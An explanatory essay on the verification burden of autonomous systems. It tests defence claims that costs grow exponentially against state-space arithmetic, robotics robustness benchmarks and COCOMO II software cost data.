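# Why verifying autonomous systems gets harder as their states and software grow

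## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses among courses of action without having been programmed for each situation individually. Engineers build such systems for places where they cannot foresee every circumstance, such as public roads, the seabed, deep space, and airspace where an enemy jams the radio link to the operator. Before anyone relies on one, someone has to show that it behaves as it should. The system's verification burden is the tests, computing time, labour and money needed to show this at a stated level of confidence.

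Since at least 2009, defence engineers in the United States have argued that the burden of verifying an autonomous system grows exponentially, both with the number of situations the system can be in and with the length of its software. The argument matters in practice because the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires such weapons to go through rigorous verification and realistic testing. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, argued that existing test practice does not account for several of those requirements, so a programme manager has to know which parts of the burden grow exponentially and which grow more slowly.

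### Checking a system, and what there is to check

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in real use. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a research plan for testing autonomy, expresses verification as the question "Did you build the system correctly?" and validation as "Is it the right solution to the problem?"

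Suppose an army orders an uncrewed supply vehicle that chooses its own route. The specification requires it to stop within 20 metres of spotting an obstacle on a dry road, and it does so every time, so it passes verification on that point. The same vehicle can still fail validation if the units waiting for supplies are at the end of a mud track and the specification doesn't cover mud.

Test and evaluation means running a system, or a simulation of it, and judging the results. Developmental testing happens during design, and operational testing happens under realistic conditions before the system is fielded. Both produce evidence for verification and validation, but testing is not the only source. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) note that engineers can sometimes prove by logic that a system meets its requirements, and that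 when the system is too complicated for this, they can prove things about a simplified model instead.

The 2015 working group also distinguished autonomy from automation, though it admitted that the debate over the two words was far from settled. Under the definition the Department of Defense adopted, an automated system needs little or no human involvement but can perform only the specific actions its designers gave it, typically as fixed responses to well-defined tasks. An autonomous system can respond to situations that were not "pre-programmed or anticipated" before deployment. Leahy and colleagues count even an intelligent robot working alone in an assembly plant as automated, because the plant controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. The supply vehicle would be automated if it drove a fixed loop inside a fenced depot, but autonomous if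 a dispatcher gave it a destination across open country and left the rest to it. Testers can check the depot version against a list of correct responses, but they have no such list for the open-country version.

A state is a complete set of values for everything that determines what the system can do next. An autonomous vehicle's state includes its position, speed, fuel, planned route and memory. Two vehicles at the same crossroads are in different states if one remembers a blocked bridge and the other doesn't, because the first may turn left while the second drives straight on. The state space is the set of all states that the system, together with its modelled surroundings, can be in. Memory enlarges the state space quickly, which the Department of Defense group raised as a separate difficulty. If the next move depends on the last three situations, and there are 1,000 possible situations,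 the tester has up to 1,000³, or a billion, histories to consider.

Source lines of code, the other quantity in the claim, are the lines of a program's text. They are a common measure of software size because they are easy to count, but they are a poor guide to the number of states. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of a program with three 32-bit integer variables, which has $(2^{32})^3 = 2^{96}$ possible states, or more than $10^{28}$. A single line can declare an array of ten such integers, which alone has $2^{320}$ possible states, while a line that prints a fixed message adds almost none.

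### Who made the claim, and on what evidence

Hoffman (2009) presents the version of the claim about software length in *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems*, an Air Force Research Laboratory briefing. Hoffman wrote that exponential increases in software size and system complexity "imply exponential growth" in the cost of certifying systems, which means getting an authority to accept them as safe to operate. According to the closing slide, the complexity of control systems for uncrewed aircraft was driving verification and validation costs "exponentially higher". Hoffman also expected that better test automation would not cut testing hours enough to solve the problem.

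The claim rested on a slide and a set of projections. The slide showed the growing size and complexity of military software, and drew in part on a 2002 conference talk about buying and maintaining avionics. The projections were for hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the real control computer to a simulated aircraft and run it through manoeuvres. The claim would need a record of what it cost to certify finished systems of different sizes, but the slide is evidence about software and the projections are a forecast.

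An undated Pentagon web page, the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, uses the same reasoning. It predicts, without giving figures, that the "projected exponential growth" in lines of code, together with algorithms that may respond differently to the same input, will "lead to prohibitive costs to test exhaustively". It also questions whether exhaustive proof is worth having, arguing that hidden assumptions in an engineer's general approach are more likely to cause trouble than gaps in the explicit coverage.

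The version about situations appears in a more prominent source, the United States Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a twenty-year research outlook. In it, the service's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, wrote of "near-infinite state systems". He argued that a highly autonomous system could meet so many inputs that nobody could test more than "an insignificantly small fraction of them". Dahm concluded that, for lack of suitable methods, only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified, and that adversaries who skipped certification could gain an advantage. The executive summary, where he makes this case, gives no count of states or cost figure. The case is an expert's judgement, and the volume labels its conclusions as the chief scientist's own.

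Later writers relied heavily on that judgement. The abstract of a talk called *Trust and Certification of Autonomous Systems* quotes Dahm's sentence about certification as "well established". The 2015 working group also quoted it, and Ilachinski restated the working group's list of difficulties. The agreement among these four documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them trace back to Dahm's.

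The 2015 group made the mechanism more explicit in its Department of Defense strategy. Under the heading "State-Space Explosion", the strategy describes a system's space of possible decisions as too large to search or test in full, and adds that it "grows exponentially as all known conditions, factors, and interactions expand". When a person or another machine reacts to the system's choices, their interaction forms a loop in which each reaction opens further possibilities. The group based its list of difficulties on workshops held in fiscal year 2013, and it argued for the exponential growth without giving data. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, describe the same growth as a multiplication of current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible courses of action.

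The strategy describes exhaustive testing in two conflicting ways, which affects how much its argument proves. In its opening pages, the group treats testing "all possible states" as standard practice that autonomy makes infeasible. Later it calls it a "misguided assumption" that engineers test today's software exhaustively at all. The later passage is right. Checking every possible state of the program with three 32-bit variables would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion checks a second. Exhaustive testing was already infeasible for ordinary software, and people fly in aircraft that run far larger programs.

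So the impossibility of testing everything cannot by itself set autonomous systems apart. A more likely difference is that they lose the usual substitutes for exhaustive testing. NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* observes that traditional systems have an established path to certification, such as the DO-178C standard for aviation software, though it may be expensive and inefficient. It is unclear whether autonomous systems have such a path. This is a serious problem, but a different one from verification costs that grow exponentially.

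### Three claims in one

The statements above run together three claims that need different kinds of support:

1. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With $n$ variables that can each take $v$ values, there are $N = v^n$ combinations.
2. The work of exhaustive checking grows in proportion to the number of states. If one check costs $c$, checking all of them costs $cN$.
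3. Verification effort grows exponentially with source lines of code. For $L$ lines the effort would be $ab^L$, with $a$ and $b$ fixed and $b$ greater than 1.

The first is arithmetic. Tripakis gives the example of a system of ten processes (parts of a program that run side by side) with ten states each, which has $10^{10}$, or ten billion, combined states. Doubling the states within each process raises the total to $20^{10}$, a little over ten trillion. Doubling the number of processes instead raises it to $10^{20}$, about ten million times as many as $20^{10}$, because the number of processes is the exponent. The supply vehicle is a mild case, with 12 factors of 4 settings each, or about 17 million combinations.

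The second claim is true when engineers check states one at a time and each check takes roughly the same effort. The claim is about that method, so it no longer applies if an engineer finds a way to cover many states with one check.

Together, the first two imply that verification takes $cv^n$ work, which is exponential in the number of variables. The phrase "exponential in state-space size" is loose wording for this combination. Taken literally, it would mean much faster growth, such as $2^N$ for $N$ states, which nobody quoted above argued for. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 states, so checking each state once takes 1,024 checks. If the work were exponential in the number of states, it would take $2^{1024}$ checks, a number with 309 digits.

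The third claim is about people and budgets, so counting states cannot settle it. Effort might instead follow a power law, in which it is proportional to size raised to a fixed exponent and grows much more slowly. The table compares the two possibilities in arbitrary units.

| Size $n$ | Linear, $n$ | Power law, $n^{1.1}$ | Power law, $n^2$ | Exponential, $2^n$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
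| 5 | 5 | 5.9 | 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.6 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 40 | 58 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |

All the columns except the linear one curve upwards, and people casually call any such curve "exponential". Power-law and exponential growth can be distinguished by how much the effort rises when the system doubles in size. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the effort by the same factor, about 2.14 for an exponent of 1.1 and 4 for an exponent of 2, however large the system already is. Under exponential growth, the factor rises with the system's size. In the last column, going from 5 to 10 multiplies the effort by 32, and going from 20 to 40 multiplies it by about a million.

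This matters for Hoffman's word "imply". Exponential growth in software size means that programs get longer by a fixed percentage each year. If software doubles in length every five years and the cost of verifying each line stays constant, total cost also doubles every five years and is 16 times higher after twenty years. If cost instead grows as length to the power of 1.1, it is about 21 times higher. In both cases cost grows exponentially over time, so the inference from exponential software growth to exponential cost growth is sound. Yet cost is linear in lines of code in the first case and very nearly linear in the second. The third claim is much stronger, because it requires each additional line to multiply the total cost by a fixed factor.

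Hoffman spoke of complexity as well as size. If complexity means the number of parts that interact, the first two claims apply again for anyone who insists on checking every combination. But that argument rests on the number of states, not the number of lines of code.

One figure in this literature counts against the third claim. The full edition of Ilachinski's 2017 study from the research organisation CNA cites an estimate that testing critical software in conventional systems costs seven times as much as developing it, and predicts a ratio at least that high for the software behind autonomous behaviour. If the ratio stays fixed as programs get longer, testing cost is proportional to development cost, so it can grow exponentially with lines of code only if development cost does too.

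## Counting the situations an autonomous system can meet

A test team can estimate the size of a state space by listing the factors that vary and multiplying together the number of values each can take. The supply vehicle's 17 million combinations come from 12 factors that might change how it drives, such as light, rain, terrain and traffic. Each factor has four values; rain, for example, can be absent, light, steady or heavy. The exact count is $4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216$, and if one simulated drive takes a minute, one computer needs about 32 years to run them all.

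The list leaves out dust, the weight of the load and radio interference. Adding them brings the total to 15 factors and about 1.07 billion combinations, which the same computer would need more than 2,000 years to check.

| Factors, 4 settings each | Combinations | Time on one computer | Time on 1,000 computers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 32 years | 12 days |
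| 15 | 1.07 billion | 2,041 years | 2 years |
| 17 | 17.2 billion | 33,000 years | 33 years |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 2.1 million years | 2,090 years |

A thousand computers would do the work a thousand times faster, but five extra factors would multiply the work by $4^5 = 1{,}024$ and cancel the gain. Using five settings per factor instead of four would raise the 12-factor count to 244 million, which would take one computer 464 years. But the work grows exponentially only with the number of factors, as in Tripakis's example of processes and their states.

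These counts assume the vehicle has no memory. A vehicle that has passed ten junctions with four options at each could have made any of $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences of choices. If it records the roads it found blocked, its next choice may depend on which sequence it made. Testing every history under every combination of the 12 factors would take 17.6 trillion runs. Testing is harder still if the vehicle learns. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, but it could affect the vehicle's behaviour on any other brown ground.

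Other vehicles multiply the count again. If the team describes another truck by ten possible positions, ten speeds and ten headings, that truck has 1,000 states. Adding it raises the 16.8 million combinations to 16.8 billion, and a second such truck raises them to 16.8 trillion. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe this "exponential explosion" of combined conditions as one reason engineers cannot predict what future autonomous systems will meet. The other two reasons they give are that engineers have little control over the surroundings and that new kinds of objects and events keep appearing. The team's count cannot include factors that nobody has thought of.

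### Why autonomy adds variables

Rain, darkness and traffic also affect ordinary trucks, but armies leave most of these conditions to the driver instead of testing the truck in all 16.8 million combinations. If the braking and steering of a driven truck depend on only four of the 12 factors (surface, slope, temperature and rain), testers have $4^4 = 256$ combinations to consider. Light and traffic affect what the driver sees and decides, and the army trains and licenses drivers separately. When the vehicle drives itself, the other eight factors also affect what the machine does, and the count rises 65,536-fold, to 16.8 million.

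Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, have described this shift in several papers. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, points out that a car's roadworthiness certificate doesn't cover off-road military use, and that a driver's car licence doesn't cover motorcycles. An autonomous vehicle needs both kinds of approval, each with its own limits. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a rifle, whose safety certification covers whether it might explode in the user's face but not whether a soldier might fire it at friendly troops. Armies manage the second risk by screening and training soldiers, and nobody tries to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. The designers of an autonomous weapon have to prevent such outcomes, and the testers may have to produce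 convincing evidence that the designers succeeded.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) note in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that testers have also relied on operators' common sense to keep test ranges safe. An autonomous system may reach the range with major bugs still in the software that replaces the operator.

The driver's work also has parts that testers of human-driven trucks never had to examine. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, divide it into perceiving, reasoning and selecting a course of action. A person who sees a brown dog isn't aware of any steps between light reaching the eye and the word "dog", but engineers have to design each step into a machine. Tate lists five reasons why an autonomous vehicle might hit a tree: it fails to see the tree, fails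 to recognise it as a tree, fails to register that trees are impassable, plans a bad path, or hits the tree to avoid something worse.

If each of those five steps had four possible results, there would be 1,024 internal sequences for every outside situation, and more than 17 billion combinations in all. This overstates the growth because the steps depend on the situation. If the same camera image always produces the same label and plan, the internal steps add no states. They add states only where the result can differ under the same outside conditions, for instance because of sensor noise, timing or memory.

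Some autonomous functions add little to the state space. An anti-lock braking system compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and Sparrow and colleagues say that ordinary testing is good enough for it. They expect the difficulty to appear gradually, as car makers add sensors and let software control more of the car's actions. The difficulty does not necessarily keep growing as the human's role shrinks. When a person and a machine share the perceiving and deciding, the person's reactions become part of the state. Tate (2019) asserts in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* that this real-time teamwork needs a more sophisticated case for dependability than full autonomy would, though the briefing gives no data for this.

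Comparisons with human drivers can mislead, because a driver also has a vast state space, made up of memories, moods and degrees of tiredness, which nobody has ever counted. A driverless vehicle may well have fewer states than a truck and its driver combined. An examiner can reasonably judge a human driver from a short drive because long experience shows how people who pass the test go on to drive. Testers of driverless vehicles lack that experience, so they can infer less from a short test.

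### An official estimate and a general argument

The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system may encounter "in the range of billions to trillions of combinations" of conditions and scenarios. It lists ten factors for weather (such as temperature and visibility), eight for terrain, and seven for background activity (such as pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic). It also includes threats and friendly forces but gives no number for either.

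The guidebook shows no calculation, but its range corresponds to between 15 and 20 factors with four settings each. The 25 factors it names would give about 34 million combinations with two settings each, 850 billion with three, and over a quadrillion with four. So the total depends heavily on how many settings the tester chooses for each factor. The count also assumes that the factors vary independently, which these don't. The angle of the sun largely determines the light, and snow doesn't lie on the ground in hot weather. The estimate is believable as a raw count, but a programme manager can't use it to decide how many tests to pay for.

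Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022), in *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, turn the same arithmetic into a general argument about complex AI. They measure complexity by the number of a system's sensors and the number of environmental conditions in which it has to work. A contingency is one combination of sensor readings and conditions. Their example is a washing machine with two sensors, one that reads the load as light or heavy and one that reads the water as mild or dirty, which makes four contingencies. Twenty such sensors would make more than a million. In general, $A$ sensors with $s$ readings each, and $E$ conditions with $t$ settings each, give

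$$X = s^A\, t^E$$

contingencies. If all four numbers are 5, $X$ is nearly 10 million.

The paper then counts the possible patterns of success and failure. The washing machine either works or doesn't in each of its four contingencies, so there are $2^4 = 16$ patterns, and in only one of them does it always work. With 20 sensors, the number of patterns has more than 315,000 digits. Testers don't have to go through all the patterns, though. If the machine behaves consistently, one test per contingency establishes which of the 16 patterns it follows, so the work is proportional to the number of contingencies, $X$.

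The formula assumes a tightly coupled system, in which the effect of any reading can depend on all the others. If each sensor's contribution is independent, testers can check the sensors one at a time, and 20 two-valued sensors need 40 checks instead of about a million. The paper's abstract likewise says that contingencies grow only linearly in loosely coupled systems. But in the paper's later formula, environmental conditions still combine with one another, so the total becomes $sA\,t^E$, which is linear in sensors but exponential in conditions. Loosening the coupling between the supply vehicle's sensors would therefore not remove the exponential growth from conditions such as light, rain, terrain and traffic.

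Haug and colleagues also assume that nobody knows anything about the design beyond these counts, though they acknowledge that engineers know a great deal in practice. An expert might know which detergent is hardest for the washing machine to work with, so the others need not be tested. They maintain that the growth is still exponential. That is true of the remaining factors, but the detergent example removes an entire factor and so divides the count by $t$. If experts can remove enough factors, the remaining combinations are few enough to test, but the formula doesn't show whether they can.

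Concluding that more contingencies lead to more accidents requires the further assumption that undesirable contingencies increase along with the total. The authors expect this increase but offer no measurements. In an opinion piece for Mind Matters, *US Military Updates Autonomous Killer Robot Policy*, Marks concludes that a system's job should be as narrow as possible where lives are at stake. The model is the Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks any radar that illuminates it.

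Suppose that 1% of all combinations cause a failure and that all combinations are equally likely. The supply vehicle then has about 168,000 failing combinations with 12 factors and 10.7 million with 15. Finding them all is much harder with 15 factors, but the vehicle fails on one drive in a hundred in both cases. Narrow missions may well be safer, but we can't conclude that from the number of combinations alone.

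A raw count of situations is an upper limit on the work of testing only if the list of factors is complete. Haug and colleagues discuss six failures and classify four as involving a situation that the designers had left out. On a television quiz show, IBM's Watson repeated an answer that the host had just ruled wrong. Self-driving cars mistook plastic bags for rocks or deer. An Uber test car whose design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians killed a woman in 2018, and a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. Testing every combination on the designers' lists would have caught none of these failures.

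### Measurements, images and sentences

Four settings for rain is a simplification, since rain can fall at any rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) distinguishes concrete driving scenarios, which fix a value for every parameter, from more abstract ones, and treats levels of abstraction as coarser or finer divisions of the possible values. Even one continuous factor has infinitely many possible values, so any finite count is a count of the groups someone has divided them into. Digital sensors make the number of values finite, but it can still be too large to be useful. Twelve sensors with 16-bit readings have $2^{192}$ possible joint readings, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$.

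A camera has far more possible inputs. One colour pixel with 256 levels each of red, green and blue has $256^3 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible values, the same as the number of combinations for the supply vehicle. Haug and colleagues calculate that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about $10^{28{,}854}$ possible versions. They allow each pixel $256 \times 3$ values, but the three colours vary independently, so the right figure is about $10^{72{,}247}$. The correction makes no practical difference, and Haug and colleagues acknowledge that even their lower figure is inflated by images of random noise that a camera is unlikely to encounter.

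Leaving out the nonsense images is hard because, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model mathematically the range of real images that a system might encounter. Katz, Corso and colleagues worked around this for a small problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They studied a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing camera, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The available verification methods divide the range of inputs into cells and check each cell as a whole. If the range of each of the 128 pixel values were divided into ten slices, there would be $10^{128}$ cells.

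The researchers therefore trained a second network, a generator, to draw the runway image from just four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and the other two represent remaining variation, such as how visible the centreline markings are. They connected the generator to the steering network and verified the two together. Dividing each number's range into ten slices gives only 10,000 cells. The method has to allow for every steering action the network might take within a cell, so the result can be inconclusive if the cells are too large.

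Katz and colleagues proved that the steering network keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image that the generator can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. The proof applies to a snowy runway only if the generator can produce images of one. The researchers measured how closely the generator could reproduce its training images, but that measurement can't reveal a kind of image missing from both the generator's output and the training set.

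Written orders are another input without a natural limit. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ strings of ten words, and infinitely many if messages can be any length. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and many of the rest mean the same thing. Engineers can avoid the problem by having the system translate every order into an entry on a fixed list. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), an evaluation of robot-control models, includes one that works this way, MINERVA, but excludes it from the main comparison because the test of reworded instructions could not be applied to it. If the supply vehicle accepted only 40 standing orders, language would be a factor with 40 settings, but dispatchers could not ask for anything else.

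### Why the raw count is not the workload

The main objection to these totals is that not every combination needs its own test. Many combinations can't happen, many are alike in every way that matters, and in many others the system can't violate the requirement no matter what it does.

A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from the starting state. Suppose the supply vehicle has four settings for temperature and four for surface, and ice occurs only at the coldest setting. Three of the 16 pairs are then impossible, and the total falls from 16.8 million to 13.6 million. The number of histories can shrink much more. If the road network offers only two usable exits at each junction, ten junctions produce 1,024 histories instead of a million. Removing unreachable states doesn't always leave a manageable number, however. According to *A Verification Framework for Component-Based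 Modeling and Simulation* (2023), even fairly small systems may have an astronomical or infinite number of reachable states. A state can also be ruled out by mistake, since ice can survive in a shaded hollow on a mild morning.

Harmless states are easier to deal with. If one of the four traffic settings is "no other road users within a kilometre", the vehicle cannot fail to give way in that setting. A quarter of all the combinations, about 4.2 million, therefore need no checking for giving way. They still matter for other requirements, such as staying out of ditches.

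The largest reductions come from merging equivalent states. In probabilistic models, two states are strictly equivalent if they agree on every property of interest and have the same chances of moving to equivalent states. Software can merge such states without changing any answer. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) gives state counts before and after merging for several standard models. The table shows three sizes of Crowds, a protocol that hides a web user's identity by passing requests around a group, and one version of a protocol for sending files over an unreliable link.

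| Model | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crowds, smallest | 104,512 | 80 |
| Crowds, middle | 8,364,409 | 120 |
| Crowds, largest | 45,421,597 | 120 |
| File transfer | 19,720 | 10,503 |

The raw number of states was a poor guide to how many remained after merging. From the smallest version of Crowds to the largest, the raw count grew more than 400-fold, while the merged count grew from 80 to 120. This is probably because group members are interchangeable, so it rarely matters which of them holds a request. In the file-transfer model, which had far fewer states to begin with, merging removed less than half of them.

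Treating interchangeable parts as identical helps less with the supply vehicle. Three other trucks with 1,000 states each have a billion joint states, and ignoring which truck is which reduces that to about 167 million. A coarser description helps more. Merging the four settings of every factor into two would leave $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations, which one computer could run in under three days, but this is safe only if the merged settings are equivalent.

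### When merging is justified

Merging states into a group is justified for a given requirement if every state in the group gets the same verdict and can lead to the same groups of next states. The same merger can be unsound for another requirement. Dawn and dusk may be equivalent for braking distance, but not for reading a sign with the low sun directly behind it.

Engineers can check both conditions for a protocol because the model specifies every possible step. For a physical system, they rely on theory. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a car tyre, which nobody could test on every combination of surface, temperature and moisture. Physics tells engineers which of these matter and how performance varies with them, so a modest number of well-chosen tests can represent the rest. According to the paper, this works when engineers know which parameters matter, there aren't too many of them,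 performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and engineers know in advance where it is likely to change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow expect that autonomous systems generally won't meet all four conditions, because there is no comparable theory for them.

Driving software can change its behaviour abruptly. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes simulated drives in which researchers narrowed a corridor step by step and recorded how often a driving agent attempted to go through. One agent, TFv6, had a clear threshold width below which it made no attempt. A test plan with a single setting for "narrow road" might cover widths on both sides of that threshold, so its result would depend on which width the tester picked.

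When a tester wrongly treats different situations as identical, the mistake usually shows up as test results that vary within the group by more than chance would explain. Repeating exactly the same test won't reveal it. The tester has to vary the conditions within the group, and even that can miss a small problem. If the vehicle fails in 1% of the situations in a group, ten random tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

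Apparently minor differences often matter in experiments on robot arms. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports results for seven vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of simulated tasks under normal conditions, but in only 40% to 63% when the evaluators disturbed things like the image, the instruction or the timing of actions. Treating the disturbed tasks as equivalent to the normal ones would have meant badly overestimating every model.

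Some mergers hold up, but one that is justified for one system has to be justified again for the next, and probably again after retraining. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that changes in lighting did little harm to six models on average, while success fell to 58% when the camera moved and to 60% when the robot itself changed. Those averages might support merging the lighting settings and keeping the camera positions separate. However, *Leap-VLA* (2026), which presents a different model, reports that model's lowest success rate, 53.5%, under extreme lighting. *LIBERO-MOR* found that models differed even more under motion blur, with one keeping 69% of its normal success rate and another keeping 2%.

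The system itself can also wrongly treat two situations as the same when the requirement calls for different responses. In *Leap-VLA*, when evaluators changed the instruction to ask for a different task, the robot's characteristic failure was to carry out the task from its training instead. Haug and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf because all its training pictures of wolves had snow in them. Because such failures produce consistent results, testers who look only for inconsistency will miss them. They need pairs of situations that look similar but require different actions. According to Leahy and colleagues, verifying that a system's internal picture matches its surroundings is an open problem.

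The type of failure can help locate the mistake. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), moving the camera made robots misjudge where things were, rewording the instruction made them misinterpret it, and extra objects disrupted their recognition. Testers can also count one fault many times. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for finding driving failures in simulation, groups near-duplicates before counting them. But two cut-ins at slightly different sideways distances may still look like separate failures if the description records only positions and speeds.

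*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) covers 11 properties of a robot's hardware, such as how far somebody has knocked the camera out of place, at five levels of severity. Testing every combination would take $5^{11}$, or about 49 million, conditions. The evaluators changed one property at a time and needed only 210 conditions, with 500 trials in each, but the results can't show what happens when a displaced camera and a worn gripper occur together. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* tests six changes separately and adds a seventh condition that combines all six. If models fail in the combined condition much more often than the separate results would predict, the factors interact, and testing them only one at a time would be a mistake.

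## Estimating verification effort from lines of code

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a cooperative of aerospace companies, government bodies and universities, runs a programme called System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI). SAVI's members combine models of an aircraft's parts to find mismatches before anyone builds the parts. In *Exponential Growth of System Complexity*, a web page that makes the case for the programme, AVSI compares the software of successive aircraft and writes that development costs "increase exponentially with SLOC" (source lines of code), but its own figures show much slower growth.

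### The aircraft figures

If effort follows a power law, it is proportional to $L^b$ for a program of $L$ lines. Two aircraft are then enough to work out the exponent:

$$b = \frac{\ln(\text{effort ratio})}{\ln(\text{size ratio})}$$

From the F-16 fighter to the F-22, the amount of code on board grew 126-fold and the estimated effort grew 204-fold, which gives an exponent of $b = \ln 204/\ln 126 = 5.318/4.836 = 1.10$. The exponent would be the same for every pair of aircraft if effort followed a power law, but it would rise with program length if effort grew exponentially.

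| Aircraft compared | Size ratio | Effort ratio | Exponent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airbus A310 to A320 | 2 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Airbus A320 to A330 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| Boeing 757 to 737-400 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.55 |
| Boeing 757 to 777 | 21 | 28.5 | 1.10 |
| F-16 to F-22 | 126 | 204 | 1.10 |
| F-16 to F-35 | 177 | 298 | 1.10 |

The A330's exponent of 1.08 is a rounding effect, since $2.5^{1.1}$ is 2.74, which rounds to 2.7. The 737-400 doesn't fit, probably because its size ratio was mixed up with the 747's. *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program* (Ward, 2012) gives line counts of 190,000 for the 757, 370,000 for the 747 and 470,000 for the 737. The 747 has 1.9 times as much code as the 757, which is the size ratio listed for the 737. The 737 has 2.47 times as much, and $2.47^{1.1}$ is 2.7, which matches its effort figure.

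Ward's counts also show that the effort estimates grow far more slowly than exponentially with lines of code. The 737 has 280,000 more lines than the 757 and took an estimated 2.7 times the effort. If every further 280,000 lines multiplied the effort by 2.7 again, the 777, with 4 million lines, would have taken about 740,000 times the effort of the 757, but AVSI's figure is 28.5 times. The F-35 has 177 times as much code as the F-16, and each line took about 68% more effort.

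The agreement on 1.10 is weak evidence because nobody measured the effort. AVSI calls the figures estimates, and Feiler, Wrage and Hansson (2010) explain in *System Architecture Virtual Integration* that the programme's cost study used a standard model, COCOMO II. That model assumes a power law with an exponent of 1.10 at typical settings, so the calculation above almost certainly recovers a setting of the model and tells us little about aircraft. The figures also cover all of software development, not just verification, so they can't establish how verification cost grows. They do contradict the word "exponentially" on the page that presents them.

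### How COCOMO II turns lines into effort

COCOMO II, the second version of the Constructive Cost Model, estimates how many person-months a software project will take. Barry Boehm published the original in 1981 and led the work on its successor at the University of Southern California. The model multiplies three things:

$$\text{effort} = A \times S^{B} \times M$$

$S$ is the program's size in thousands of lines, and $A$ is a constant fitted to past projects. $M$ combines up to 17 adjustments for factors such as the reliability the customer requires and the programmers' skill. These scale the whole estimate, but only $B$ determines how effort grows with size.

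Five ratings set the exponent $B$. They cover how familiar the kind of product is, how much freedom the developers have in meeting the requirements, how thoroughly they have settled the architecture and its risks, how well the people involved work together, and how mature the organisation's processes are. According to the *COCOMO Quick Reference*, $B$ is 0.91 plus 0.01 times the sum of the ratings. Typical ratings add up to 18.97, which gives a $B$ of 1.10, and the worst ratings give 1.23. If all five are very good, $B$ falls to 0.97, and large projects take slightly less effort per line than small ones.

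Suppose the supply vehicle has a million lines of code, is the first of its kind and has to meet a rigid specification. It then gets the worst ratings for familiarity and freedom. If its other ratings are typical, $B$ is about 1.145, and the project needs 37% more effort than a typical one of the same length. Doubling the code would multiply the effort by 2.21, compared with 2.14 for a typical project.

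An exponent above 1 means that each line takes more effort in a larger program. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* gives two main reasons: more people have to keep one another informed, and engineers have to design, integrate and test the connections between parts. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty people form 190, so even if everyone had to talk to everyone else, the communication overhead would grow roughly as the square of the team's size, which is still a power law.

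Careful early design matters more as projects grow. *The ROI of systems engineering*, an analysis of the 161 projects in the COCOMO II database, compares projects that did minimal work on architecture and risk with those that did it very thoroughly. After adjusting for other influences, projects that did minimal work cost 18% more if they were small and 92% more if they were very large. The COCOMO II formula gives these percentages for programs of 10,000 and 10 million lines, and 63% for a vehicle with a million lines of code.

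The manual calls $B$ the "scale (or exponential) factor", which may also help to explain the loose use of "exponential". If the exponent stays fixed as the program grows, effort follows a power law in program size, though COCOMO II does make effort exponential in the ratings. For a program of 100,000 lines, each extra rating point multiplies the effort by $100^{0.01}$, or about 1.047, until the ratings reach their maximum.

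A model that assumes costs follow a power law can't prove that they do, but the assumption is widely shared. *Software Intensive Systems Data Quality and Estimation Research* (Boehm 2012), a report for the Pentagon, presents the same general formula as the basis of most cost models for military software. It also finds that output per person falls as programs get longer, which is consistent with an exponent above 1. Strongly exponential growth would be hard to miss in data on programs of very different lengths, as the 777 calculation suggests.

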